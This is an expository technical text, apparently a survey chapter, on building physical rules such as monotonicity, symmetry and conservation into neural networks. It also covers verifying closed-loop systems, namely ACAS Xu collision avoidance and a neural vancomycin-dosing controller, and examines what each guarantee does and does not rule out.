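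L(f) + λ·R(f), where R(f) = E[ Σ max(0, −∂f/∂x_ℓ)² ].

L(f) is the usual prediction error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over the inputs x_ℓ that should never lower the output, and E is the average over inputs drawn uniformly from the domain. Only slopes with the wrong sign add to the penalty, each by its square. For an input that should lower the output, such as insulin, the penalty reverses the sign of the slope.

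The toy network from the section on verifiers, f(v) = ReLU(2v − 1) − ReLU(3v − 4.5), has a slope of −1 on the upper half of [0, 3] and no negative slope elsewhere. Its penalty is therefore ½ × 1² = 0.5. Training can reduce the penalty by making the falling part less steep or moving it out of the domain.

A program cannot compute this average exactly for a large network, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from 1,024 random inputs at each training step. If the falling part covers a thousandth of the domain, one batch misses it about 36% of the time, but later batches will include it. A violation that covers a billionth of the domain could easily be missed throughout training, because ten thousand batches contain about ten million inputs and have only about a 1% chance of including one from that region. When a network has many input variables, a region this small can still contain realistic cases.

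Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained glucose-prediction networks with a penalty but no verifier. They trained a separate network for each of 25 people, 13 from a Manchester study and 12 from the public OhioT1DM data set. The penalty compares two predictions instead of measuring a slope. The second prediction uses a record of active insulin increased by half, and any resulting rise in predicted glucose is penalized. A matching term penalizes the network if carbohydrates lower the predicted glucose.

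Some of the networks were also trained with "masking", which randomly hides glucose readings so that the network has to rely on its other inputs. Each group therefore has two comparisons in which only the penalty differs. The table shows how much each extra unit of insulin changes the predicted glucose over two hours, in mg/dL.

| Training | Manchester | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, no penalty | +0.07 | +1.70 |
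| Masking and penalty | −5.24 | −3.37 |
| No masking, no penalty | −1.98 | −0.52 |
| Penalty, no masking | −7.06 | −7.27 |

The penalty lowers the response by 5 to 7 mg/dL per unit in all four comparisons, so it works on average. But the penalized networks still predict no drop in glucose for between 7% and 16% of the tested doses. Adding masking or a penalty also made predictions five minutes ahead somewhat less accurate. The networks with neither had the lowest errors, at 7.0 and 5.0 mg/dL.

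Some violations remain partly because the penalty applies to a single five-minute step, while the test feeds each prediction back into the network for two hours. Suppose extra insulin lowers the first predicted reading, as it should. If the network has learned that a sudden fall often precedes a rebound, the lower reading can raise the next prediction. The rule would hold over many steps if each prediction also never fell when an earlier glucose reading rose, but the penalty does not require this.

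### Raising the penalty until the verifier accepts

Liu and colleagues add a verifier to the penalty. They train a network with penalty weight λ = 1 and compute a lower bound on its smallest slope over the whole domain. If the bound is zero or more, the network is monotone and they stop. Otherwise they multiply λ by ten and train again. The guarantee comes from the last verification, so it holds even though the penalty is computed only at sampled points.

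The original penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so the paper adds a small positive margin b. It gives the modified penalty as max(b, −∂f/∂x_ℓ)², which doesn't correct slopes between −b and 0 because it is constant there. The intended formula is probably max(0, b − ∂f/∂x_ℓ)², which penalizes every slope below b.

The loop can fail in two ways. A large λ can make training break down, in which case Liu and colleagues use smaller training steps. The verifier can also run out of time, and then a larger penalty may not help. Kushner and colleagues' ordinary network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it should be small enough for this approach.

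### Weights that cannot break the rule

An architecture can guarantee a property, so that it doesn't need to be verified after training. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) gives a standard sufficient condition for a network to be monotone, which is that all weights are zero or positive and the activation function never decreases. Raising an input then cannot lower the output of any neuron in the first layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

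When only some inputs need to be monotone, not every weight needs a sign constraint. Kushner and colleagues multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output. If none of these products is positive, raising that input can never raise the output. In their constrained network, the weights from insulin to the first layer are zero or negative, and the weights in later layers are zero or positive. The first-layer weights for glucose can have either sign. Whenever a training step gives a constrained weight the wrong sign, the program sets it to zero.

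The verifier found no violations in this network, as the mathematics guarantees, and the network's error on this problem was the same as the ordinary network's.

However, sign constraints impose more than monotonicity. If a ReLU network has one input and no negative weights, neurons can only switch on as the input rises, and each one adds to the slope. The output can therefore curve upwards but never level off. This suits the stopping distance of a car, which rises faster and faster with speed, but not a quantity that approaches a limit. For example, the function

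ReLU(2v − 1) − ReLU(2v − 3)

rises from 0 to 2 and then stays there. It is monotone, but it has a negative weight, so the sign test rejects it. The slope test accepts it.

In Kushner and colleagues' constrained network, neurons that receive insulin can only switch off as the dose rises. Each additional unit therefore lowers the predicted glucose by no more than the previous unit did. This may be a reasonable assumption about insulin, but it comes from the architecture, not from the rule they set out to impose.

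In *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020) avoid this limitation by also using neurons that compute min(0, z). The output of these neurons stops increasing once z reaches zero, so the slope can fall again while all weights remain zero or positive.

### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues compared their train-and-verify networks with networks of the same structure that had non-negative weights. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the error in predicting how many comments a blog post will receive.

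| Data set | Train and verify | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| Loan defaults | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 66.3% | 64.7% |
| Blog comments (lower is better) | 0.158 | 0.168 |

Train-and-verify did better every time, but each result is an average of only three runs. The difference is clear for the blog comments, but for the loans and X-rays it is no larger than the spread between runs. The comparison does not include an unconstrained network, so it cannot show how much requiring monotonicity itself worsens performance.

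Sign constraints exclude monotone networks that training would otherwise find. In one of the verified networks, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product. The network was still monotone because other paths outweighed the negative ones wherever those were active.

Networks with sign constraints can also be hard to train. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) sets the initial weights entering each neuron to add up to about a constant c. Training works with c = 1.4, but with c = 5 the network fails to fit even a simple function of one variable. A plausible explanation is that positive weights cannot cancel each other. If the activations passed signals on unchanged, five layers would multiply a signal by about 5 with c = 1.4 and by about 3,000 with c = 5.

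Wang and colleagues make training easier with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output using learned factors. A factor can be negative and reverse the order that the weights preserve, so the design no longer guarantees monotonicity. The researchers accept occasional violations as a result.

Wang and colleagues test their method on simulations of two systems that are monotone in their starting state, a population model and a biochemical circuit. Imposing monotonicity reduced the prediction error in only nine of twelve comparisons, although they summarize the results as showing that the constraint reduces errors. The three exceptions were all networks that predicted the biochemical circuit from 100 past states. After 3,500 steps, the relative error was 0.038 without monotonicity, 0.175 with it, and 0.033 with a second constraint added, that the predicted system settles down.

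These studies suggest that the drawbacks of imposing monotonicity depend mostly on how an architecture enforces it, and less on monotonicity itself. For a network small enough to verify, train-and-verify seems the better choice because the network can represent more functions. For a larger network, sign constraints may be the only way to get a guarantee, and the engineer should then check that the architecture can still represent curves that level off.

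### Staying close to a trusted model

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, limit the network's output instead of its weights. They divide the input domain into cells and run a trusted reference model at sample points in each cell. The lowest and highest results, Lo and Up, become the limits for that cell. If f(s) is the network's raw output for an input s, the final output is

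Lo + σ(f(s))·(Up − Lo),

where σ is a function with values between 0 and 1. The output cannot leave the range from Lo to Up, whatever the network has learned.

For glucose, the reference is a linear model with negative weights on insulin, so more insulin always lowers the glucose it predicts. The network learns from a simulated patient and predicts glucose 25 minutes ahead, with meals among its inputs. Sridhar and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one and with one trained by the augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of a penalty during training. To test the insulin rule, they raised the insulin in each test case by a random amount between 0.6 and 1.0 and recorded any rise in predicted glucose. They give no units for the results.

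| Training | Largest violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| 1,000 cells | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| 1,500 cells | 0.20 | 0.0027 |
| 2,000 cells | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

The Lagrangian penalty reduced the largest violation by less than 1%. With 2,000 cells, the largest violation was about 20 times smaller than in the ordinary network, and the average violation was about 500 times smaller. All the methods had similar accuracy, though the cell-based networks were slightly more accurate.

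This result is limited evidence against penalties because the Lagrangian method penalized distance from the reference model, not a wrong response to insulin. A network can move closer to the reference on average without correcting its slope, so the result does not show how Liu and colleagues' penalty would have performed.

The cell-based design does not guarantee monotonicity either. If a cell's limits are 110 and 130 mg/dL, the prediction can rise from 112 to 128 as insulin increases within that cell. Smaller cells usually have narrower limits, which explains why the violations shrink but do not disappear. Because the limits come from samples, they may also miss the reference model's true extremes.

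Sridhar and colleagues also tried the design on a simulated car that stands still with no throttle. The ordinary and Lagrangian networks predicted that the car would drift away, while the cell-based networks predicted that it would stay almost in place. The cell-based networks needed fewer than 300 training steps, compared with 12,000 for the Lagrangian network. Their prediction error on ordinary driving was similar or slightly higher.

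### Building in conservation and symmetry

The same formula can enforce an energy balance. For the braking car from the section on derivations, the heat from braking could be

Q = ½m(v₀² − v₁²) − 20 kJ·σ(r),

where r is the network's raw output. For a 1,500 kg car that slows from 30 to 20 m/s, Q then always lies between 355 and 375 kJ. The network only has to learn how much energy goes to the air and the tyres. The formula computes v₀² exactly, which also avoids the problem that a ReLU network can only approximate a parabola with straight pieces.

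A Hamiltonian neural network builds conservation in more deeply. It learns one function H of position q and momentum p and derives all motion from it:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along any predicted path, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. The network therefore conserves H whatever its weights are, apart from small errors from computing the path in discrete time steps. However, the H it has learned may differ from the real energy.

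A Hamiltonian network can go wrong when modeling a braking car. It can fit the constant deceleration by treating the brakes as an uphill slope, with H = p²/(2m) + Fq for a braking force F. The fit is perfect until the car stops, but the network then predicts that the car rolls backwards.

For a mirror symmetry, an engineer can run the network on an encounter s and on its mirror image s′ and combine the two steering commands:

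ω_new(s) = ½[ω(s) − ω(s′)].

If the original commands are 6° per second to the left for an encounter and 4° per second to the right for its mirror image, the new ones are 5° per second to the left and 5° per second to the right. The symmetry is exact, but the network must run twice. This method cannot raise the average squared error if the correct commands are symmetric and each encounter is as common as its mirror image. If the two original errors are e and e′, the new error is (e − e′)/2, and its square is never larger than the average of e² and e′².

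If the correct commands are not symmetric, the result can be dangerous. Suppose the rules require a right turn of 3° per second both in a nearly head-on encounter and in its mirror image, and the network has learned this correctly. The two commands cancel, and the aircraft flies straight ahead.

Hevapathige and Seneviratne (2026), in *From Specification to Architecture*, report that networks with built-in symmetry lead in predicting molecular properties. This is a favourable case because rotating an isolated molecule does not change its energy. They also conjecture that architectures with provable constraints need much less training data, since there are fewer functions to choose from.

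Hevapathige and Seneviratne warn that combining several constraints can break some of them. For example, an engineer might make the steering commands symmetric and then limit them to what the wheels can do next. If the wheels can currently turn further left than right, the limit makes the commands asymmetric again. The order of the two steps matters, and people currently work out such details by hand for each problem.

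### When the imposed rule is wrong

A network that always satisfies a rule gives no evidence that the rule is true. The energy formula above never allows more than 375 kJ of heat, but the correct answer can be higher on the downhill road from the earlier example. The network would still pass every check of the balance, and more training data would not correct the error.

A penalty makes it easier to detect a rule that conflicts with correct predictions. Following such a rule more closely raises the prediction error, which an engineer can see by varying the penalty weight λ. If the rule is built into the network, the only sign may be a higher error that looks like ordinary bad training. Hevapathige and Seneviratne prefer built-in rules because a network trained with a penalty may break the rule on unfamiliar inputs, but this is a strong argument only if the rule still holds for those inputs.

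The insulin rule is well founded but easy to satisfy. A forecast that repeats the last glucose reading satisfies the weak form of this monotonicity rule, because it ignores insulin. Although that forecast would be useless for choosing a dose, it was more accurate than every neural network at 60 and 120 minutes in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests.

The size of the response matters as well as its direction. The Manchester participants' dosing settings are based on one unit of insulin eventually lowering glucose by 32 mg/dL on average. At the decay rate Ibrahim and colleagues use, about half of a dose has worn off after two hours, which would suggest a drop of roughly 16 mg/dL by then. The penalized networks predict a drop of 5 to 7 mg/dL. The comparison is rough, and Ibrahim and colleagues claim only to test the direction, but someone who used these networks to plan a dose could give far too much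 insulin.

A simulator allows a better test because it can run the same virtual patient twice with different doses. Sridhar and colleagues could have compared each network's response with the simulated patient's, but their test of the insulin rule only counts rises in predicted glucose. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) examined whether a network uses a law internally. In *LAWFUL*, they found that half the components of a radar-predicting network accounted for 91% of its agreement with the Doppler law. Neither test covers a whole course of treatment. Sirman et al. (2026) point out in *Vancomycert* that network verifiers cannot handle differences between patients or unlimited time spans, so their drug-dosing proof also models the patient.

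## Whole-system analysis of collision avoidance and drug dosing

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the most studied closed loops controlled by neural networks. Two researchers searched the closed loop for collisions after its networks had passed most of a set of network-level checks.

### A lookup table in 45 networks

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn to avoid another one (the "intruder"). Its designers precomputed the best advisory for a very large number of situations and stored the results in a table. Even a reduced version of the table needs over 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks trained to imitate the table take up less than 3 MB.

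The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction θ, its heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories has its own network, which takes the other five inputs. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3°. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It repeats this every second, using τ and the previous advisory to select the network.

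### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. Some properties apply to nearly all the networks and others to only one. The table gives the seven that the paper explains in words.

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 |
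| Much the same situation | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 network |

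Katz and colleagues also proved the other three properties, each for one network. They ran 171 checks in total, of which 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The first property alone took about 110 hours of computing.

The properties rest on different kinds of knowledge. The rule for an intruder directly ahead comes from geometry, because two aircraft flying straight towards each other will meet unless one of them turns. The first property combines a fact about motion, that a distant, slow intruder leaves plenty of time, with a design goal, that the system should not order unnecessary turns. "Strong right" for an intruder on the left partly reflects how the designers expect the alerts to look, since physics alone would often allow other ways to avoid a collision.

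The 35 refutations of the second property came from a problem with the property itself. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which can outweigh the intruder's distance, and Katz and colleagues accepted this behaviour. The last counterexample in the table was a real error. The network's output disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

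### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the complete system prevents collisions. They assumed in its favour that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system faces harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

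An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range. It counts as a collision if they later come within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The ownship's speed can be from 30 to 366 m/s, and the intruder's can be up to 366 m/s.

The first of the method's two main ideas is state quantization, which means rounding the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network receives them. A bounded region then contains only finitely many possible inputs, so the researchers can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its neurons.

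The second idea is to work backwards. Bak and Tran divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, the method goes through these steps:

1. Assume a last advisory, such as "strong left", and calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate this calculation is exact.
2. Run the networks on the rounded states in that earlier set. Keep the states where a network really gives "strong left" and drop the rest, because they could not have led to this collision.
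3. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, the collision cannot happen in the rounded system. If one of them lies outside the system's range, the method has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

Working backwards saves effort because most encounters never come close to a collision, and the method does not have to examine them.

A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore replay it with the original networks and no rounding and, if the aircraft miss each other, make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original one. A proof for the rounded system would not cover the original networks, although an engineer could build the rounding into the aircraft.

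### The collisions

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four of the collisions in detail.

In the first, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The networks issue a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

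In the second, more worrying case, the intruder comes from behind while the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks then turn the ownship back into that path and cause a collision that would not have happened without them. Developers often judge such systems by whether they reduce total collisions in simulations, but a system can do this and still cause some collisions itself.

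In the third collision, the ownship flies at 294 m/s, and the aircraft start 75 seconds away from losing vertical separation. In the fourth, the intruder is fairly slow, at 119 m/s, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the angle θ jumps from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision.

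They could prove the rounded system safe only under narrower conditions. One proof covers every intruder speed but requires the ownship to fly at 305 to 366 m/s. It took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. Those ownship speeds are close to the speed of sound near the ground, about 340 m/s, so few unmanned aircraft would benefit. Another proof took about a minute but fixes the ownship's speed at 61 m/s and the intruder's at 56 m/s.

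Random testing finds some of these failures but misses the less obvious ones. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. The same-altitude collisions typically involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, according to the paper's averages, although its text reverses the two. In 150 million such simulations, no collision involved an ownship flying faster than 138 m/s, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 269 m/s. These rates do not measure the risk in real traffic, because the simulations drew every speed and direction with equal probability.

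### Why the ten properties did not exclude them

Six of the ten properties apply to only one network each, and all ten apply only to certain situations. Some are also too permissive even where they apply. For example, the property for an intruder directly ahead excludes "clear of conflict", but a turn in the wrong direction still satisfies it.

A collision results from a series of advisories, so covering more situations would not be enough. In *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list this cumulative effect among the main difficulties of verifying such systems. For example, an aircraft flying at 30 m/s and turning by 3° per second follows a circle with a radius of about 570 m and is back where it started after two minutes. Each second of that turn could look reasonable on its own, yet the aircraft may return to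 the intruder's path just as the intruder gets there. To exclude this, a property of single advisories would have to account for what the networks will advise over the next two minutes and how the aircraft will respond.

A network-level property could target the jump in θ directly. The scores for θ = −180° and θ = 180° should be the same whatever the other four inputs are, and a query over two copies of the network could check this symmetry to within a tolerance. However, this property would not address the late turn or the turn back into the intruder's path.

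The networks compress an early prototype of the ACAS Xu table, so these results do not show that ACAS Xu as a whole is unsafe. The study also leaves open whether the table itself would lead to the same collisions. It might in the late-turn case, if the table has the same 18.5 km range as the networks trained on it.

### Test problems for the closed loop

Other researchers have tried to make closed-loop analysis of these networks a standard task. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021) introduced closed-loop test problems and analysed selected scenarios by following sets of states forwards in time. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, point out that earlier work allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty around each scenario. They propose eight problems of increasing difficulty. The easiest varies only the intruder's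 starting position, and the hardest also varies the intruder's speed and heading and the ownship's speed.

Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations of each problem. In the hardest problem, with the aircraft at the same altitude, about 8 encounters per million ended in a collision. (This reads the published rates as percentages, as the column headings label them, which is consistent with Bak and Tran's average of about 11 per million.) The rate rose to between 411 and 599 per million when the intruder turned steadily in one direction. Assuming that the intruder flies straight is therefore very favourable, although in some of these encounters the ownship was too slow for any advisory to prevent a collision. Sheikhi and Bak also suggest adding position errors of 100 feet, imperfect turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second.

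They consider the hardest problem beyond the reach of current verification tools. In any case, no tool could prove the system safe as it stands, because collisions have already occurred in the simulations. A verifier could prove safety only for part of the range, as Bak and Tran did for very fast aircraft.

### Agreeing with the whole table

Another response is to replace the short list of properties with a single demanding one, that the system always give the same advisory as the lookup table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trace this idea to a hybrid design that Damour and colleagues published in 2021. In that design, a network handles most inputs, and a small table called the "safety net" stores the correct advisory wherever the network might be wrong.

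The earlier design divides the input space into boxes whose edges are values from the full table. A verifier checks whether the network's possible advisories in each box match the table's. If it cannot confirm a match, the table's entries for that box go into the safety net. During flight, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there. The study covered 304,000 boxes, for aircraft at the same altitude and fixed speeds of about 134 and 126 m/s. The network agreed with the table in roughly 95% of cases, and the safety net needed less than 0.2 MB.

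Christensen and colleagues run the network at every point of the table's grid instead of using a verifier. They use two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal turns and one for climbing and descending. The horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, or about 2.2 million in total, and the vertical system has about 36 million. The best networks were right for at least 97% of the data, and the safety net corrected the rest. Together, the networks and safety net were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal turns and more than ten times smaller for climbing and descending. The networks had more trouble with the horizontal table. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the same jump between −180° and 180°, and suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which do not jump.

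Checking grid points gives a weaker guarantee than checking boxes. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the intruder's direction, which are 9° apart if they are evenly spaced. A network could be right at 9° and 18° but wrong at 13°. The system could round every input to the nearest grid point, but the advisory would then be for a slightly different encounter. The horizontal system also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 61 m/s, so it leaves out the large differences in speed behind many of Bak and Tran's collisions.

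Agreement with the table would have fixed the error that Katz and colleagues found for "weak left". But if the table turns an aircraft into an intruder's path, a system that always agrees with it will do the same. A closed-loop analysis is therefore still needed, with the table in place of the networks. Bak and Tran's backward search should suit this task, since a network with rounded inputs already behaves like a large lookup table.

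### Deriving the network property from the hazard

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman et al. started from the harm they wanted to prevent and worked out which network property would be sufficient to prevent it. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Their network takes a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. The safety requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however long treatment lasts.

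The proof uses a standard model that treats the body as a single volume V. A dose D, taken by mouth, enters the blood at a rate set by a constant k_a and leaves it at a rate set by k_e. After a time t, it contributes the concentration

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V·(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

This rises to a single peak and then falls. The time of the peak depends only on k_a and k_e, and its height is proportional to the dose, so it can be written as p·D for a constant p. If c is the concentration just before a dose and f(c) is the dose that the network chooses, the property is

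c + p·f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c from 0 to C_safe.

The other four inputs can take any value in their permitted ranges. Exponentials appear only in the constant p, which the researchers replace with a safe numerical bound. The property is therefore linear in the network's input and output, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

In an invented example with k_a = 1 per hour, k_e = 0.1 per hour and V = 40 litres, the concentration from a dose peaks after about 2.6 hours, and a 1,000 mg dose adds 19.4 mg/L at that peak. If the limit is 30 mg/L and the blood already contains 15 mg/L, the network may give at most 775 mg.

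The result for one dose extends to any number of doses by induction. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when the network sets a dose. The new dose adds at most p·f(c), and the contribution of earlier doses can only fall because they are past their peaks. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. Sirman et al. checked this argument with Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

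Sirman et al. describe an earlier approach, VerSAILLE, which takes control actions that a separate proof has shown to be safe and derives from them the property that a network must satisfy. Its developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance. Dosing is an easier problem because a single number describes the danger, and giving no drug always lets that number fall eventually. An aircraft has no equally simple safe action, because flying straight can also lead to a collision.

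### What the dosing proof depends on

The proof holds for any patient whose constants are known, but someone has to supply them. If V in the example is 30 litres, not 40, the permitted 775 mg raises the concentration to about 32 mg/L, above the limit. The network also has to receive the correct concentration. A reading 3 mg/L too low could allow a dose that takes the true concentration as much as 3 mg/L over the limit.

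The dosing interval must be at least as long as the time to peak concentration. Otherwise, the concentration from an earlier dose could still be rising when the next dose is given. An interval of 12 hours easily meets this condition.

A larger problem is the assumption that patients take the drug by mouth. Hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The formula would need to change before the proof could apply to that treatment. Treating the body as a single volume is also a simplification, and Sirman et al. acknowledge that more accurate models exist.

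The printed equations also have a gap, because they calculate later concentrations from the network's doses alone and omit any drug already in the blood at the start. In the example, about 4.5 of the initial 15 mg/L would remain after 12 hours. The omission looks easy to fix by adding the initial amount as a term that only decreases over time.

When the drug concentration is at the limit, the property allows only a dose of zero, but the network always outputs a small positive number. Sirman et al. therefore require the dose to be tiny whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and treat such doses as zero. The equipment that delivers the drug would also have to treat them as zero.

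Rocq accepts the network property as an assumption without checking the verifier's work, so an error in the verifier could invalidate the whole result. The property also sets no minimum dose, and Sirman et al. did not evaluate how well their network treats an infection.

### Monotone systems and checks at the corners

Monotonicity can simplify the proof about the whole system when the physical system is itself monotone. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study systems that move in steps from a state x to a new state F(x, u), where u is an input. Such a system is monotone if x ≤ y and u ≤ v always imply F(x, u) ≤ F(y, v). When a state consists of many numbers, x ≤ y means that no number in x exceeds its counterpart in y.

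A simplified drug example shows why this helps. Suppose x is the concentration just after an injection, 30% of the drug remains at the next one, and each injection adds u, which is between 0 and 10 mg/L. The new concentration is 0.3x + u. A lower concentration or smaller dose always gives a lower result, so one calculation, with the highest concentration and the largest dose, can prove that a patient who starts at or below 15 mg/L stays at or below it. The result is 0.3 × 15 + 10 = 14.5 mg/L.

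With many variables, the safe region has a more complicated boundary. Alavi and colleagues describe it with a barrier certificate, a function B that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones. If B is at most some level δ now, it must stay at most δ after the next step. In a more general version, this condition can involve several previous steps. They prove that a monotone system is safe exactly when a monotone certificate of this general kind exists, provided that increasing any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe.

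To check a certificate, they divide the states into boxes. If B ≤ δ at a box's lowest corner, they require that B ≤ δ also hold one step after its highest corner, with the largest input. If any state in the box satisfies B ≤ δ, the lowest corner does too, so the test cannot miss that state. Its next state is no higher than the highest corner's next state, so B stays at or below δ there too. A finite number of simulator runs therefore covers infinitely many states.

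Alavi and colleagues trained a monotone network to serve as B. They certified a model of 13,659 connected oscillators in about 13 minutes with 13,666 samples, while two competing methods ran out of memory or failed to finish within 12 hours. However, a traffic example with only two variables needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate used a lookback of just one step. The guarantee depends on an accurate simulator and on the system being monotone, which the method assumes from prior knowledge.

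The method does not fit collision avoidance directly, because an aircraft that moves far enough past an intruder is safe again, whereas a drug concentration above the limit stays dangerous if it rises further. Alavi and colleagues mention drug delivery as a suitable case but did not test it.

A dosing network can make even that case harder. A good network gives less drug when the concentration is higher, but if it reduces the dose too sharply, the closed loop is no longer monotone. In the injection example, this happens when the dose falls by more than 0.3 mg/L for each extra 1 mg/L in the blood. The calculation above avoids the problem by allowing any dose from 0 to 10 mg/L, however the network chooses it. The network then only needs a proof that its output stays within a plausible range. The drawback is that the maximum dose is fixed, whereas *Vancomycert* proposes a property that allows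 a larger dose when the patient has little of the drug in the blood.

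## How much of the hazard the properties cover

*Vancomycert* starts its dosing proof from a harm and works back to a property of the network. For properties from physics, an engineer usually starts with a known law, derives a property from it, proves that the network satisfies the property, and only then asks which accidents it rules out. In the running example, the accident occurs when a car or an aircraft needs more distance to stop than estimated and whoever is steering finds out too late.

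### Five causes of the same hazard

The car from the earlier formula, travelling at 20 m/s with a reaction time of 1 s and a friction coefficient of 0.7, needs 49.1 m to stop. At least five things can leave the driver with less than that distance.

The estimate can have a local dip, so that it is too short at 20 m/s but long enough at 19. It can also be too short at every speed. Even a perfect network can receive a wrong input. If the speedometer shows 18 m/s when the car is travelling at 20, the network returns 41.6 m, which is correct for 18 m/s but too short for the actual speed. The road can also be outside the input domain, for example icy when the proof covers only dry and wet surfaces. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car needs about 224 m. People can also misuse a correct output. If the network estimates only the braking part, 29.1 m, and the driver takes it for the whole stopping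 distance, the driver underestimates that distance by 20 m.

The table marks which causes a proof from each family excludes for an estimator whose only output is a distance.

| Cause | Monotonicity | Symmetry | Conservation | Plausible output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dip | Yes, for the inputs it covers | Only if the mirror image has no dip | Not applicable | Only below the floor |
| Underestimation everywhere | No | No | Not applicable | Only below the floor |
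| Wrong input | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Conditions outside the domain | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Misuse of the output | No | No | Not applicable | No |

The single "yes" represents only partial coverage, because monotonicity prevents the estimate from falling as speed rises but allows it to stay flat. If the estimate is correct at 20 m/s and then stays at 49.1 m up to 25 m/s, it is 21.4 m short of the 70.5 m the car needs at 25 m/s.

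However, monotonicity protects against some input errors, which the table leaves out. If someone enters a wrong input on the cautious side, such as "wet" for a dry road, the estimate is at least as long as it would have been with the right input. Monotonicity doesn't protect against errors in the other direction.

### An estimator that always gives half the distance

An estimator can satisfy the property and still be dangerous. Suppose it always returns exactly half the true stopping distance. At 20 m/s, it gives 24.6 m when the car needs 49.1 m to stop. A driver who relies on this estimate and sees an obstacle 30 m ahead would expect to stop in time, but would hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s.

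This estimator is monotone in speed, reaction time and grip, because halving a monotone function leaves it monotone. Its estimate of 24.6 m for a stop from 20 m/s is also above a physical lower bound. With a friction coefficient of 1 and no reaction time, a car that relies on its tyres needs at least 20.4 m to stop from that speed on a level road.

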